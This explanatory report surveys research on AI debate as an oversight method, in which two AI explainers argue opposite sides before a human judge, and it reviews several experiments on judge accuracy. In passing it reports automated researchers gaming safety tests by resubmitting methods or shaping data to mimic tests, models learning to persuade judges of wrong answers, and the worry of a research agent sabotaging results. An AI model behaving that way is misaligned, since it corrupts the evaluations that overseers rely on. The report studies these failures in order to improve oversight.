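# Opposing AI Briefings: Two Models Argue For and Against, and a Human Decides

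## What is an opposing AI briefing, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An opposing AI briefing consists of two AI-written cases, one for a result or course of action and one against it, which a person reads before deciding. The AI systems that present the reasons and evidence are the *explainers*. The *judge* reads the arguments and gives the verdict, and is human unless the text says "AI judge". The format comes from debate, a method that three researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

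Suppose an AI system reports to a research lead at an AI company that it has found a new training method that stops a language model from deceiving its users. One AI explainer argues that the result holds, and another argues that it does not. The lead has perhaps an afternoon to decide whether to accept or reject the result.

The lead is fictional, but work of this kind exists. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built automated researchers on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten faults, including deception. For up to 48 hours, each one repeatedly proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received a score on a set of safety tests. The automated researchers produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them, so Chen and colleagues required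 a short paper on each method, written before any results came in.

Both sides of a briefing could draw on what Chen and colleagues found, and a lead who heard only one side would get an incomplete picture without hearing anything false. The side arguing for the result could say that the top method for each of the ten faults also beat the untrained model on a *held-out* test, one that the automated researchers never saw, and that the gains held on models up to 4.7 times the size. The side arguing against it could say that the top score was the best of roughly 150 noisy ones, so luck probably accounts for part of it. It could add that 2.4% of the 1,601 runs involved cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, or building training data to imitate the test. Chen and colleagues excluded the runs they caught, but they may have missed others.

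### The trouble with a single explanation

Ordinarily, the AI system that did the work also explains it, and the lead signs off. A lead reviewing a new method usually has nobody to ask who already knows the answer, so the decision depends heavily on that explanation. By contrast, for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a group at Princeton University and elsewhere gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' own authors grade the output.

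That explanation may not describe how the system reached its answer, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Yet *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI system's answers, including the incorrect ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) attributes the problem to people making their decision after seeing the AI's output. They then have to tell accurate advice from inaccurate advice, which the lead is badly placed to do.

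Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the extreme case "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments had more than 1,300 participants, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), and The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. It is unclear whether an expert with a stake in the outcome would do so as often. If the lead does accept the AI's output this way, their signature adds no check, but they can still be blamed for the decision. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* calls this position the "moral crumple zone", a phrase from the academic Madeleine Clare Elish that refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

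*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most remedies into two kinds, those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. An opposing briefing aims to get the lead to consider the evidence by adding more AI-written text. The second explainer is meant to find whatever the first one left out.

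### How a briefing runs

The steps below adapt the debates in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) to the research lead's case. The participants in those debates were mostly students from the New York University debate team.

1. The lead fixes a question with two answers that exclude each other. "Does this method reduce deception in models it was not developed on?" will do; "Is this method any good?" will not. Before reading anything, the lead writes down a first opinion as a probability, say 60% that the result holds.
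2. Chance assigns the sides. One explainer must defend the result and the other must attack it, whatever either would have answered if asked directly.
3. Both write their opening cases at the same time, without seeing each other's. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose simultaneous turns because speaking second can be an advantage. They also held each turn to 100 words, so that human judges would keep paying attention.
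4. Rebuttals follow. The attacker says that the winning score is the best of about 150. The defender replies that nobody picked the winner by its score on the held-out test, and it did well there too. The attacker answers that Chen and colleagues chose the method they ran on larger models *because* it did best on that same held-out test. The defender falls back on Petri, a tool that audits a model in simulated adversarial conversations. No selection took place on those audits, and the chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every fault.
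5. The lead asks questions. Which faults were the exceptions, and was deception one of them? In the debates of Michael and colleagues the judge could also tell a debater what still needed proving, and updated the probabilities every round.
6. The lead stops when another round no longer seems worth the time, and gives the verdict: a final probability and a decision to accept or reject.

The format has many variants. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) add a stage before the arguments to give background to judges who have not read the underlying material. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, the judges read a finished debate and did not question the debaters, which is probably closer to how a busy person would read a briefing.

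Michael and colleagues scored their judges with the formula

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who extends the debate twice and ends at 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.25. One who ends at 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.4. Over many debates the best policy under this rule is to report one's real degree of belief and to stop once further argument has little left to add. The rule needs somebody who knows the correct answer, however. In an experiment the researchers know it, and the judges of Michael and colleagues learned it after each debate. The research lead may find out months later, or never.

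### The terms of measurement

Six terms recur in the experiments.

| Term | Meaning | In the research lead's case |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two explainers defend opposite answers and can rebut each other. | One explainer defends the training result, the other attacks it, and each replies. |
| Consultancy | One explainer argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. | A coin toss decides whether the lead's only explainer argues for the right verdict or the wrong one. |
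| Information gap | The explainers can read evidence that the judge cannot. | Both explainers have the full training logs; the lead sees only the lines they quote. |
| Unaided accuracy | How often judges are right before, or without, any AI argument. | Going by the reported score alone, the lead calls 12 of 20 such results correctly, or 60%. |
| Over-reliance | A person accepts an AI's wrong answer and could have done better without it. | The lead rightly doubted the score, then read a fluent defence and approved a method that does not work. |
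| Calibration | The match between how confident judges are and how often they are right. | Of the results to which the lead gives an 80% chance, about 80% hold up. |

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which is an odd baseline. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Zhang and colleagues observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a situation with the same structure. But the coin toss makes the consultant far less reliable than a good AI adviser would be. For that reason, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the single explainer in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* defend its own answer instead.

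Researchers wanted to study judges facing an AI that thinks better than they do. No such AI existed, so as a substitute they created an information gap by giving the debaters a text that the judge could not read. Carro and colleagues did without the hidden text and had their debaters, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, argue about little-known scientific and technological developments before people with no expertise in them. The research lead is between these two cases, because they may open the logs but don't have time to read them.

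Unaided accuracy matters because a judge who picks the right answer after a debate may have known it all along. Carro and colleagues therefore asked their judges for an answer and a confidence rating both before and after the debate.

### Where the idea comes from

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two AI agents, judged by a human. The agents receive a question or a proposed action, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

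In their example, two agents, Alice and Bob, advise a human judge on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge does not need to know about passports beforehand or hear everything there is to say about either place. Each agent picks the objection most damaging to the other, and the argument follows that single line of objections and replies until it reaches a question the judge can settle.

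Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for a computer. Replace the human with a fast but limited program $H$ that answers yes or no. Alone, it can settle only the questions $q$ that it can compute for itself, $H(q)$. If one agent may hand it a worked answer $x$, it can settle any question for which some convincing $x$ exists, $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. Add an opponent who may reply with any objection $y$, and the first agent wins only with an answer that survives them all:

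$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

More rounds add more layers. With perfect play and a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the size of the question, $H$ can judge any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy, but it does show why a second explainer is useful. It lets the lead learn whether a convincing case survives an attack, and not just that such a case exists.

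They wrote that whether the premise holds for real people was an empirical question, and they worried that judges might just keep their existing beliefs. Their own test involved no people. Two search programs, one assigned the true label of a handwritten digit and the other a false one, took turns revealing pixels to a small image classifier that served as the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the programs chose the six. Eight years later, Liu and colleagues tested the premise with human judges and found that devices such as padding and jargon shifted verdicts towards whichever side used them.

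In the lead's case, suppose the new method got its score because its training data was built to imitate the test. The defender then has to keep a false story consistent under questioning, while the attacker only has to point to the data. The premise holds here only if the attacker can find the flaw and the lead can recognise it once the attacker points it out.

An opposing briefing also differs from the original game in that its sides are assigned. Irving and colleagues let both agents choose their answers, including the same answer, and counted it as a strength that neither had to lie. An opposing briefing always includes a case against, so the existence of that case is not evidence for the lead about the method, though its content can be.

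### A training signal or a decision

Irving and colleagues intended their debates for training AI agents, not for informing decision-makers. The human's verdict would serve as the reward, so that the agents would learn that honesty wins. After training, the system could answer questions directly, without a debate.

Research on training models through debate continues. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to convince the judge that wrong answers were right. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. No human gave a verdict. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, address a worry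 close to the research lead's, that an AI research agent might sabotage its company's work by producing false results. They also propose training the agent through debate, but their argument covers only settings where a few errors do little damage.

In the second use, the verdict is itself the decision. The lead reads the briefing and approves the method, which then goes into the next model. This report is mainly about the second use, but most of the experiments were designed for the first. Elasky and colleagues say they study debate as a way of labelling rewards and "not mainly as human assistance", and Carro and colleagues present even their human judges as a source of training signals. Their findings are still relevant to the lead's decision, because both uses need a judge who picks the right answer.

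They carry over only in part. Training uses many verdicts, so scattered mistakes can average out, whereas the lead gives one verdict on one method. Irving and colleagues also expected honesty from agents that had trained at the game until lying no longer helped them win. A company that prompts an off-the-shelf model to argue a side uses the format without that training, so it lacks this reason to expect honest explainers.

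The lead needs a briefing that supports independent judgment, meaning a verdict that follows the lead's own assessment of the evidence and would change if that evidence changed. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on the debate research agenda, expresses the hope that the human will have "fully understood why that answer is correct" and will defer little to the model. The lead could instead rely on the format, trusting a verdict because two sides argued, without being able to check that the debate was sound. If both explainers run on the same model, and that model misses the flaw in the training data, the lead will read a debate that never mentions it. The central question is whether hearing both sides restores independent judgment or only moves the lead's reliance from one AI's answer to the debate format.

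## Do people find the truth more often when two advocates hold evidence they cannot see?

Researchers can count how often a judge is right much more easily than they can measure whether the judge has judged independently. To count this, they need questions whose answers they know and the judge cannot guess. Four studies from 2022 to 2024 took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. People can answer the questions after reading the whole story, but often not after skimming it.

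In all four studies the explainers read the story, and the judge chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one. The studies differ in how much of the story the judge could see, which probably explains most of why their results disagree.

### Two studies that found no benefit

The earliest of the four studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), involved no AI. The researchers paid 14 freelance writers to argue for assigned answers, a task they hoped models would later do. Each writer defended an answer in at most 500 characters and attached one to three quotations from the story. When a judge picked their answer, writers earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

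The 194 judges were crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question to look at the whole story. In some rounds they had only the story, and in others they also had the quotations from both sides, or the quotations and both arguments. With the story alone, they chose correctly 62.5–70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. The range rose to 72.3–74.0% with the quotations, and it was 67.7–71.7% when the judges could also read the arguments.

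So the quotations helped judges, but adding arguments to them did not. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 reported that they ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading, and they did about as well as the others. The arguments still had some influence. Judges were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose a side for every ten extra words in its argument, even though arguments for the right answer were no longer than arguments for the wrong one.

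The two writers on a question never replied to each other, and Parrish and colleagues suspected that this was the problem. To test this, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired ten writers later that year to attack the existing arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). They also kept only the top 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, and gave them five minutes per judgment and the option to abstain.

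Judges who had the story and quotations but no arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. Judges who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and with 16 judges the study could have missed a small effect in either direction. Parrish and colleagues then changed the payments so that judges did best to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Wrong answers fell to between 13% and 14%, whether or not judges read the arguments.

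The judges could look for the answer themselves, which is a likelier explanation than poor writing. The researchers graded a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments out of ten, and each category averaged above seven. But if a reader has the story open and a quotation that links to the relevant passage, an advocate may have little left to add.

### Taking the story away

Michael and colleagues showed each judge the question, the two answers and whatever the debaters chose to reveal, but never the story itself. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were verbatim. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Without the debaters' help, judges would probably have been right about half the time, although nobody measured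 this separately.

With its charge of 0.05 for each extra round, the scoring rule puts a price on the judge's patience. Suppose a well-calibrated judge is 90% sure. The expected score for stopping now, leaving aside the rounds already paid for, is

$$0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx -0.47$$

If one more round would make the judge 92% sure, the same calculation gives about −0.40, or −0.45 after the penalty for the round, so a gain of only two percentage points is enough to justify continuing. A judge who reports 50% and stops at once always scores −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates between humans and −1.24 in consultancies with a human consultant, so the average judge in the consultancies would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start.

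Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between humans, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies with a single human consultant. If the two formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and they revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

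The same experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human explainers showed no benefit from debate. Judges were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies. GPT-4 was a weak debater in 2023. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for the humans. It was also bad at deceiving judges. When it defended a wrong answer as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer and 60% when a human consultant defended a wrong one. GPT-4's consultancies therefore did well partly because judges could tell when it was lying, which they may not be able to do with a better model.

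### What went wrong in the debates

Michael and colleagues read every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 in all, and labelled the causes, often several per debate. Each percentage below therefore represents only a handful of cases.

In 46% of these debates, the debater with the right answer failed to use important evidence from the story. In 38%, that debater made a clear argument and the judge missed it. A quarter ended after one round, before either side could answer the other's opening, and another 8% ended as soon as the judge changed sides, so nobody could challenge the new reasoning. The scoring rule gave judges a reason to continue, but Michael and colleagues suspect that reading another round took time and effort that the score didn't count. The research lead with one afternoon is under the same pressure to stop early. A rule against deciding in the first round,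 or in the same round as a change of mind, would prevent both errors and add little work.

In consultancies, by contrast, the judge never got the decisive passage out of a consultant who had a reason to hide it in 52% of the wrong verdicts. A more careful judge could have avoided many of the errors in debates, but it's much harder to ask for a passage you don't know exists.

Judges were also overconfident when they were most certain. When they gave an answer at least a 95% chance of being correct after a debate between humans, they were right 88% of the time.

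### Was it a negative result?

When the paper came out, one critic argued that it was effectively a negative result with an optimistic title. The study reported a significant difference in accuracy between only two of its four conditions, human debate and human consultancy, with a p-value just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The critic could not tell whether the researchers had corrected for multiple comparisons. Though never optimistic about debate, the critic had expected an effect larger than ten points.

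One author replied that he considered the result positive and would have said in the paper if he thought otherwise. He wrote that an experiment like this one could fail to detect an improvement even if debate is a good method, and that the next tests needed harder questions, stronger judges and stronger debaters. A second author argued from the error analysis that careful judges could have avoided many of the mistakes in debates, which did not seem true of consultancies, so accuracy with better judges might reach 90% or more. Another reader argued that the researchers don't spin everything as a success, since some of them had put null results in the titles of the two 2022 papers.

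The replies are convincing about the researchers' good faith but less so about the size of the effect. A rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests that the true advantage of debate over consultancy could be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. The multiple-comparisons objection is weaker than it looks, because the comparison between debate and consultancy with human experts was the main question, not one the researchers chose afterwards.

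The choice of judges is a bigger concern. Six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team, and the second author disclosed that he and the lead author were the two judges with perfect records, on 36 debates between them. Without those debates, accuracy would be about 79%. A fair comparison would also exclude the two from the consultancies, but the published figures do not allow that. When Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences in skill between judges, the gap between debate and consultancy stayed just significant (p = 0.0487). They also began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not develop the consultancy condition until June, so the judges' experience and the mix of participants differed. On its own, the study is weak evidence that debate beats consultancy.

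### A larger study with AI debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) provided stronger evidence a few months later in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They again hid the story from the judges, but all their debaters were AI models. For the main test with human judges, they used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates ran for three rounds.

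The researchers recruited 30 people through an annotation company, trained them as judges, and kept 21 based on how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions. They did not select for correct answers, because someone supervising a more knowledgeable AI would have no list of correct answers to check against. Unlike the research lead, though, the 21 judges had practised on several batches of debates before the final test.

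In that test, human judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. The gap was significant both when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the explainers (p = 0.048). Because the same 21 people judged the same 47 questions, the evidence is weaker than 953 independent judgments would be. The unaided accuracy of 60% is a rougher figure because it comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions.

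Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why debate helped in their study but not in the 2022 studies: their debates could go on for as long as the judge wanted, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not see the story. Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds and found that judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript. Debate still helped, so the hidden story is the most likely reason for the difference.

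The percentages below are comparable only within a row, because the questions, the judges and their access to the story all changed between studies.

| Study | Explainers | Judge's access to the story | Right with both sides | Right in the comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Human writers | 90 seconds | 67.7–71.7% | 72.3–74.0% (quotations only) |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Human writers | 5 minutes per judgment | 72.2% | 74.8% (quotations only) |
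| Michael and colleagues | Human debaters | None | 84% | 74% (consultancy) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | None | 78% | 80% (consultancy) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | None | 88% | 78% (consultancy) |

Whether consultancy is a fair opponent for debate is a separate question.

The judges in this study were also more cautious than the earlier ones, and in debates they tended to be right more often than their stated confidence implied. When Khan and colleagues counted only the verdicts that judges gave with at least 75% confidence after reading a finished debate, accuracy rose to 94%. Those verdicts covered 65% of the questions. A decision-maker could accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further tests, but only if the same calibration holds for the kind of question at hand.

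### Why persuasive debaters helped and persuasive consultants did not

Khan and colleagues found that whether a more persuasive AI was more dangerous depended on whether it had an opponent.

They held a tournament between 20 debaters, all versions of GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3, with GPT-4-Turbo as the AI judge. Every pair argued each question twice and swapped sides, so that no debater gained from drawing the easier answer. From the results they computed Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which a debater rated $E_1$ should beat one rated $E_2$ with probability

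$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Plain Claude 2.1's rating was set to zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling had an average rating of 141 across several AI judges, so it should win about 69% of its debates against plain Claude 2.1. The rating measures only how often a debater persuades the judge, and computing it doesn't require knowing the right answers.

The researchers then used the right answers to rate each debater separately on arguing for the right answer and arguing for the wrong one. Debaters did better when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. In a test on 400 other questions, copies of the same model debated each other, and the AI judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. The trend also held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge.

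With consultants, the AI judge instead became less accurate as best-of-N sampling made them more persuasive. Khan and colleagues attribute this to training from human feedback, which had already made the models good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so selecting the most convincing of many drafts improved the defense of wrong answers more. In a debate, the same selection also improves the replies. A story usually contains more evidence for the right answer, so a debater who searches harder finds more of it to use against an opponent's false claim. A consultant's false claim goes unanswered unless the judge happens to ask the right question.

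Almost all of this evidence comes from AI judges. The tournament, the 400-question test and the trend for consultants involved no people. Khan and colleagues ran one smaller check with human judges, using two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60). As the trend predicts, the judges were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, and the weaker consultants misled them less. But the two weaker models gave very similar results, even though their ratings were more than twice as far apart as those of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and AI judges probably differ in what persuades them. In the experiment of Michael and colleagues, replacing GPT-4 with skilled human advocates raised accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies, which is consistent with the trend, but neither change was significant by itself.

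Judges may also have seemed more accurate than they were because models with honesty training sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers reduced this by rewriting the prompts and choosing the most tempting wrong answer. They did not test models inclined to deceive, and they say it is unclear whether debate would work with such models.

### The work done by verified quotations

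In the study by Khan and colleagues, a program compared every quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It marked exact matches as verified and all other quotations as unverified, and the judges had instructions to trust only the verified ones. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the trials, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

Khan and colleagues tested how much quotations mattered, using GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge. The judge was least accurate when it read arguments without quotations, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate when it read only quotations, and adding arguments lowered its accuracy. Similarly, quotations helped the 2022 crowdworkers but arguments did not. These studies do not show that human judges would do better without arguments when they cannot see the story, but the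 comparison suggests that much of debate's benefit comes from the evidence it brings out.

However, the advocates chose those quotations, and in 67% of the debates that the human judges got wrong, Khan and colleagues attributed the error to poor choices by the advocate with the right answer. Often the story contained a line that settled the question, but the advocate never used it.

The check covers only the wording of quotations, so a verified quotation can still mislead if the next sentence in the story reverses its meaning. The judge then depends on the opponent to quote that sentence. Without any check, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge who had never seen the original could not tell which story was real.

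### What the information gap builds in

Hiding the story gave the researchers a clean test, but it also gave the judge several advantages that the research lead lacks.

A quotation from a story is the best possible evidence here, because the question is only about the story. The lead's explainers could quote training logs, and a program could check the quotations against the logs. But the lead wants to know whether the method reduces deception in other models, and the logs are only indirect evidence of that. If the automated researcher built its training data to imitate the test, the score will be misleading even though the log records it accurately.

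The researchers also tried to use only questions with one right answer out of two. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. Michael and colleagues filtered their questions similarly, but their debaters still rated about 10% of them as completely arguable. The lead's question may not have one right answer, since a training method may reduce deception in one model and do nothing in another. "It holds" and "it does not hold" would then both be partly wrong, and neither explainer has a reason to tell the lead so.

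The judges also had no opinion to defend, since hardly anyone has views about the plot of an obscure story. The lead, by contrast, starts at 60% and may have promised colleagues a working method. Michael and colleagues note that they did not test judges who held strong views.

The evidence that debate helps comes from cases where the debaters can see text that the judge cannot. In earlier trials, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten standard benchmarks, with no hidden text. On nine of them, it was less accurate as a judge than when it answered alone. Claude 2, a weaker model, also gained nothing from judging debates between GPT-4 models. These models are now old and no people took part, but the trials show that the benefit seen with hidden stories may not appear when the judge has other grounds for an answer. Carro and colleagues studied that case in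 2026, with human judges and far stronger debaters.

Like the crowdworkers in Parrish and colleagues' study, the lead can open the underlying record and look around for a few minutes. The arguments did not help those crowdworkers. But in a few minutes a person can skim a fair part of a 5,000-word story and almost none of the logs from 1,601 training runs. The larger the record, the more the lead resembles a judge who cannot see it. None of the four studies varied the length of the record, so they do not show how long it must be before advocates begin to help.

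## Does it still work on real questions about which people already have opinions?

In two later studies, judges assessed factual claims about the real world instead of stories, and gave an answer before any argument began. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 because many people hold strong views on it. Carro and colleagues chose scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In both studies, judges were right more often after a debate than before it, while consultancy did not help.

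### Strong views about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges marked claims as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One claim was that pregnant women with the virus have a higher risk of severe illness. All 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

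The explainers ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They could cite web pages that the judges could not open, including misinformation sites that supported the false answer, so they still had information the judges lacked. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds, and judges could question the explainers.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, over 448 consultancies. Mainstream judges' accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptics improved with both, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy.

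Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues stress debate's advantage over consultancy in final accuracy, which was 15.2 points for mainstream judges (p < 0.01) and 4.7 points for sceptics (p = 0.2, not significant). These figures differ because consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy and raised the sceptics'. However, a test of whether debate's advantage differed between the groups was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

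Debate also improved calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the judge's confidence as a fraction and $o_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, and consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After a consultancy, then, the judges' confidence was less informative than a constant 50% would have been.

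The comparison between formats has a weakness, because all 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Part of the gap could therefore come from better judges or more practice. The starting figures were similar, so the selected judges did not know much more at the outset. The seven-point gain is safer evidence because it compares the same judges before and after a debate, though less careful readers might gain less.

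A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, published at the NeurIPS conference, adds claims about climate change. It reports that debate's advantage over consultancy ranged from 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The 10-point advantage was on COVID-19, so the advantage on climate was presumably nearer 4.

The judges' opinions also had less to do with the claims than the design suggests. Sceptics were initially only two to four points less accurate than mainstream judges. Someone's view of vaccines is a poor guide to whether they know that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, so a judge with a strong opinion about the subject did not necessarily have one about each claim.

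### Weak views about unfamiliar science

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the judges' general views affected their answers. Judges first chose between two general statements, such as whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research and gave up on the idea. In the main debate group, judges with the right general belief chose the right specific statement 61.7% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those with the wrong general belief.

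The experiment covered ten topics, with ten pairs of specific statements each. After exclusions, 507 people across five conditions each read one debate or took part in one consultancy. In the main debate group (92 people), accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). In the consultancy group (80 people), it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debates were probably easier to judge because a debater defending a false specific statement also had to stick to the false general belief. In the supersonic debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, while the other cited Concorde. Carro and colleagues imposed this rule because models with honesty training might otherwise end up agreeing. Without it, a debater could have admitted that Concorde flew and disputed only the ban, which would be harder for a judge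 to see through. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no experts in the fields checked them.

### Is 57.6% better than guessing?

Guessing between two answers is right half the time. The debate group's starting accuracy was almost nine points below that and ten points below the consultancy group's. A group that starts low partly through bad luck will tend to do better the second time, even if it has learned nothing, so the final accuracy is worth testing on its own.

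Of the 92 people in the debate group, 53 ended with the right answer. Their final accuracy is compatible with guessing (p ≈ 0.18 against 50%, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 67%), and it isn't significantly higher than the consultancy group's 48.8% (p ≈ 0.3). The debate group's gain in accuracy was significantly larger than the consultancy group's (p ≈ 0.03 on a rough test), but comparing gains favours debate because its group started low.

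Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole improvement. In the debate group, 23 people changed their answer, 19 of them from wrong to right. If they had picked again at random, about 59% of the switches, or 13 or 14, would have gone from wrong to right, because 59% of the group had started out wrong. The chance of 19 or more is about 1.4%.

People in two other groups also read a debate and answered alone before a group discussion. Adding them to the main debate group gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The final figure is clearly above 50% (p ≈ 0.002, treating the answers as independent). So debate probably did help, but by about ten points rather than sixteen. Even the combined figure is not significantly above the consultancy group's (p ≈ 0.11), partly because that group had only 80 people.

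### Did the learning carry over to related claims?

Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. For example, after reading about the 1970s ban, they might have to say whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people who answered about the claim they had read about. The difference was not significant, and Carro and colleagues say this suggests that the benefit of debate transfers to related claims.

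A non-significant difference does not show that two groups are equal, because a large difference can go undetected in small groups. The 95% interval that Carro and colleagues report runs from a 15-point advantage for the related claims to a 13-point advantage for the debated ones. If nothing had carried over and people had guessed, the true figure for related claims would be 50%, which is 7.6 points below 57.6%. That difference is well inside the interval, so the data are consistent with both full transfer and no transfer.

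To show that the two groups were similar, the researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a gap they could ignore, say five points, and find that the whole interval fell within that range. That would take roughly 750 people per group. They could show transfer more directly by finding that people judged related claims more accurately after a debate than without one. But nobody answered the related claim before reading, and the 50.6% starting accuracy that Carro and colleagues report is for a different claim. The final accuracy of 58.4% is also not significantly above chance.

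### What average accuracy hides

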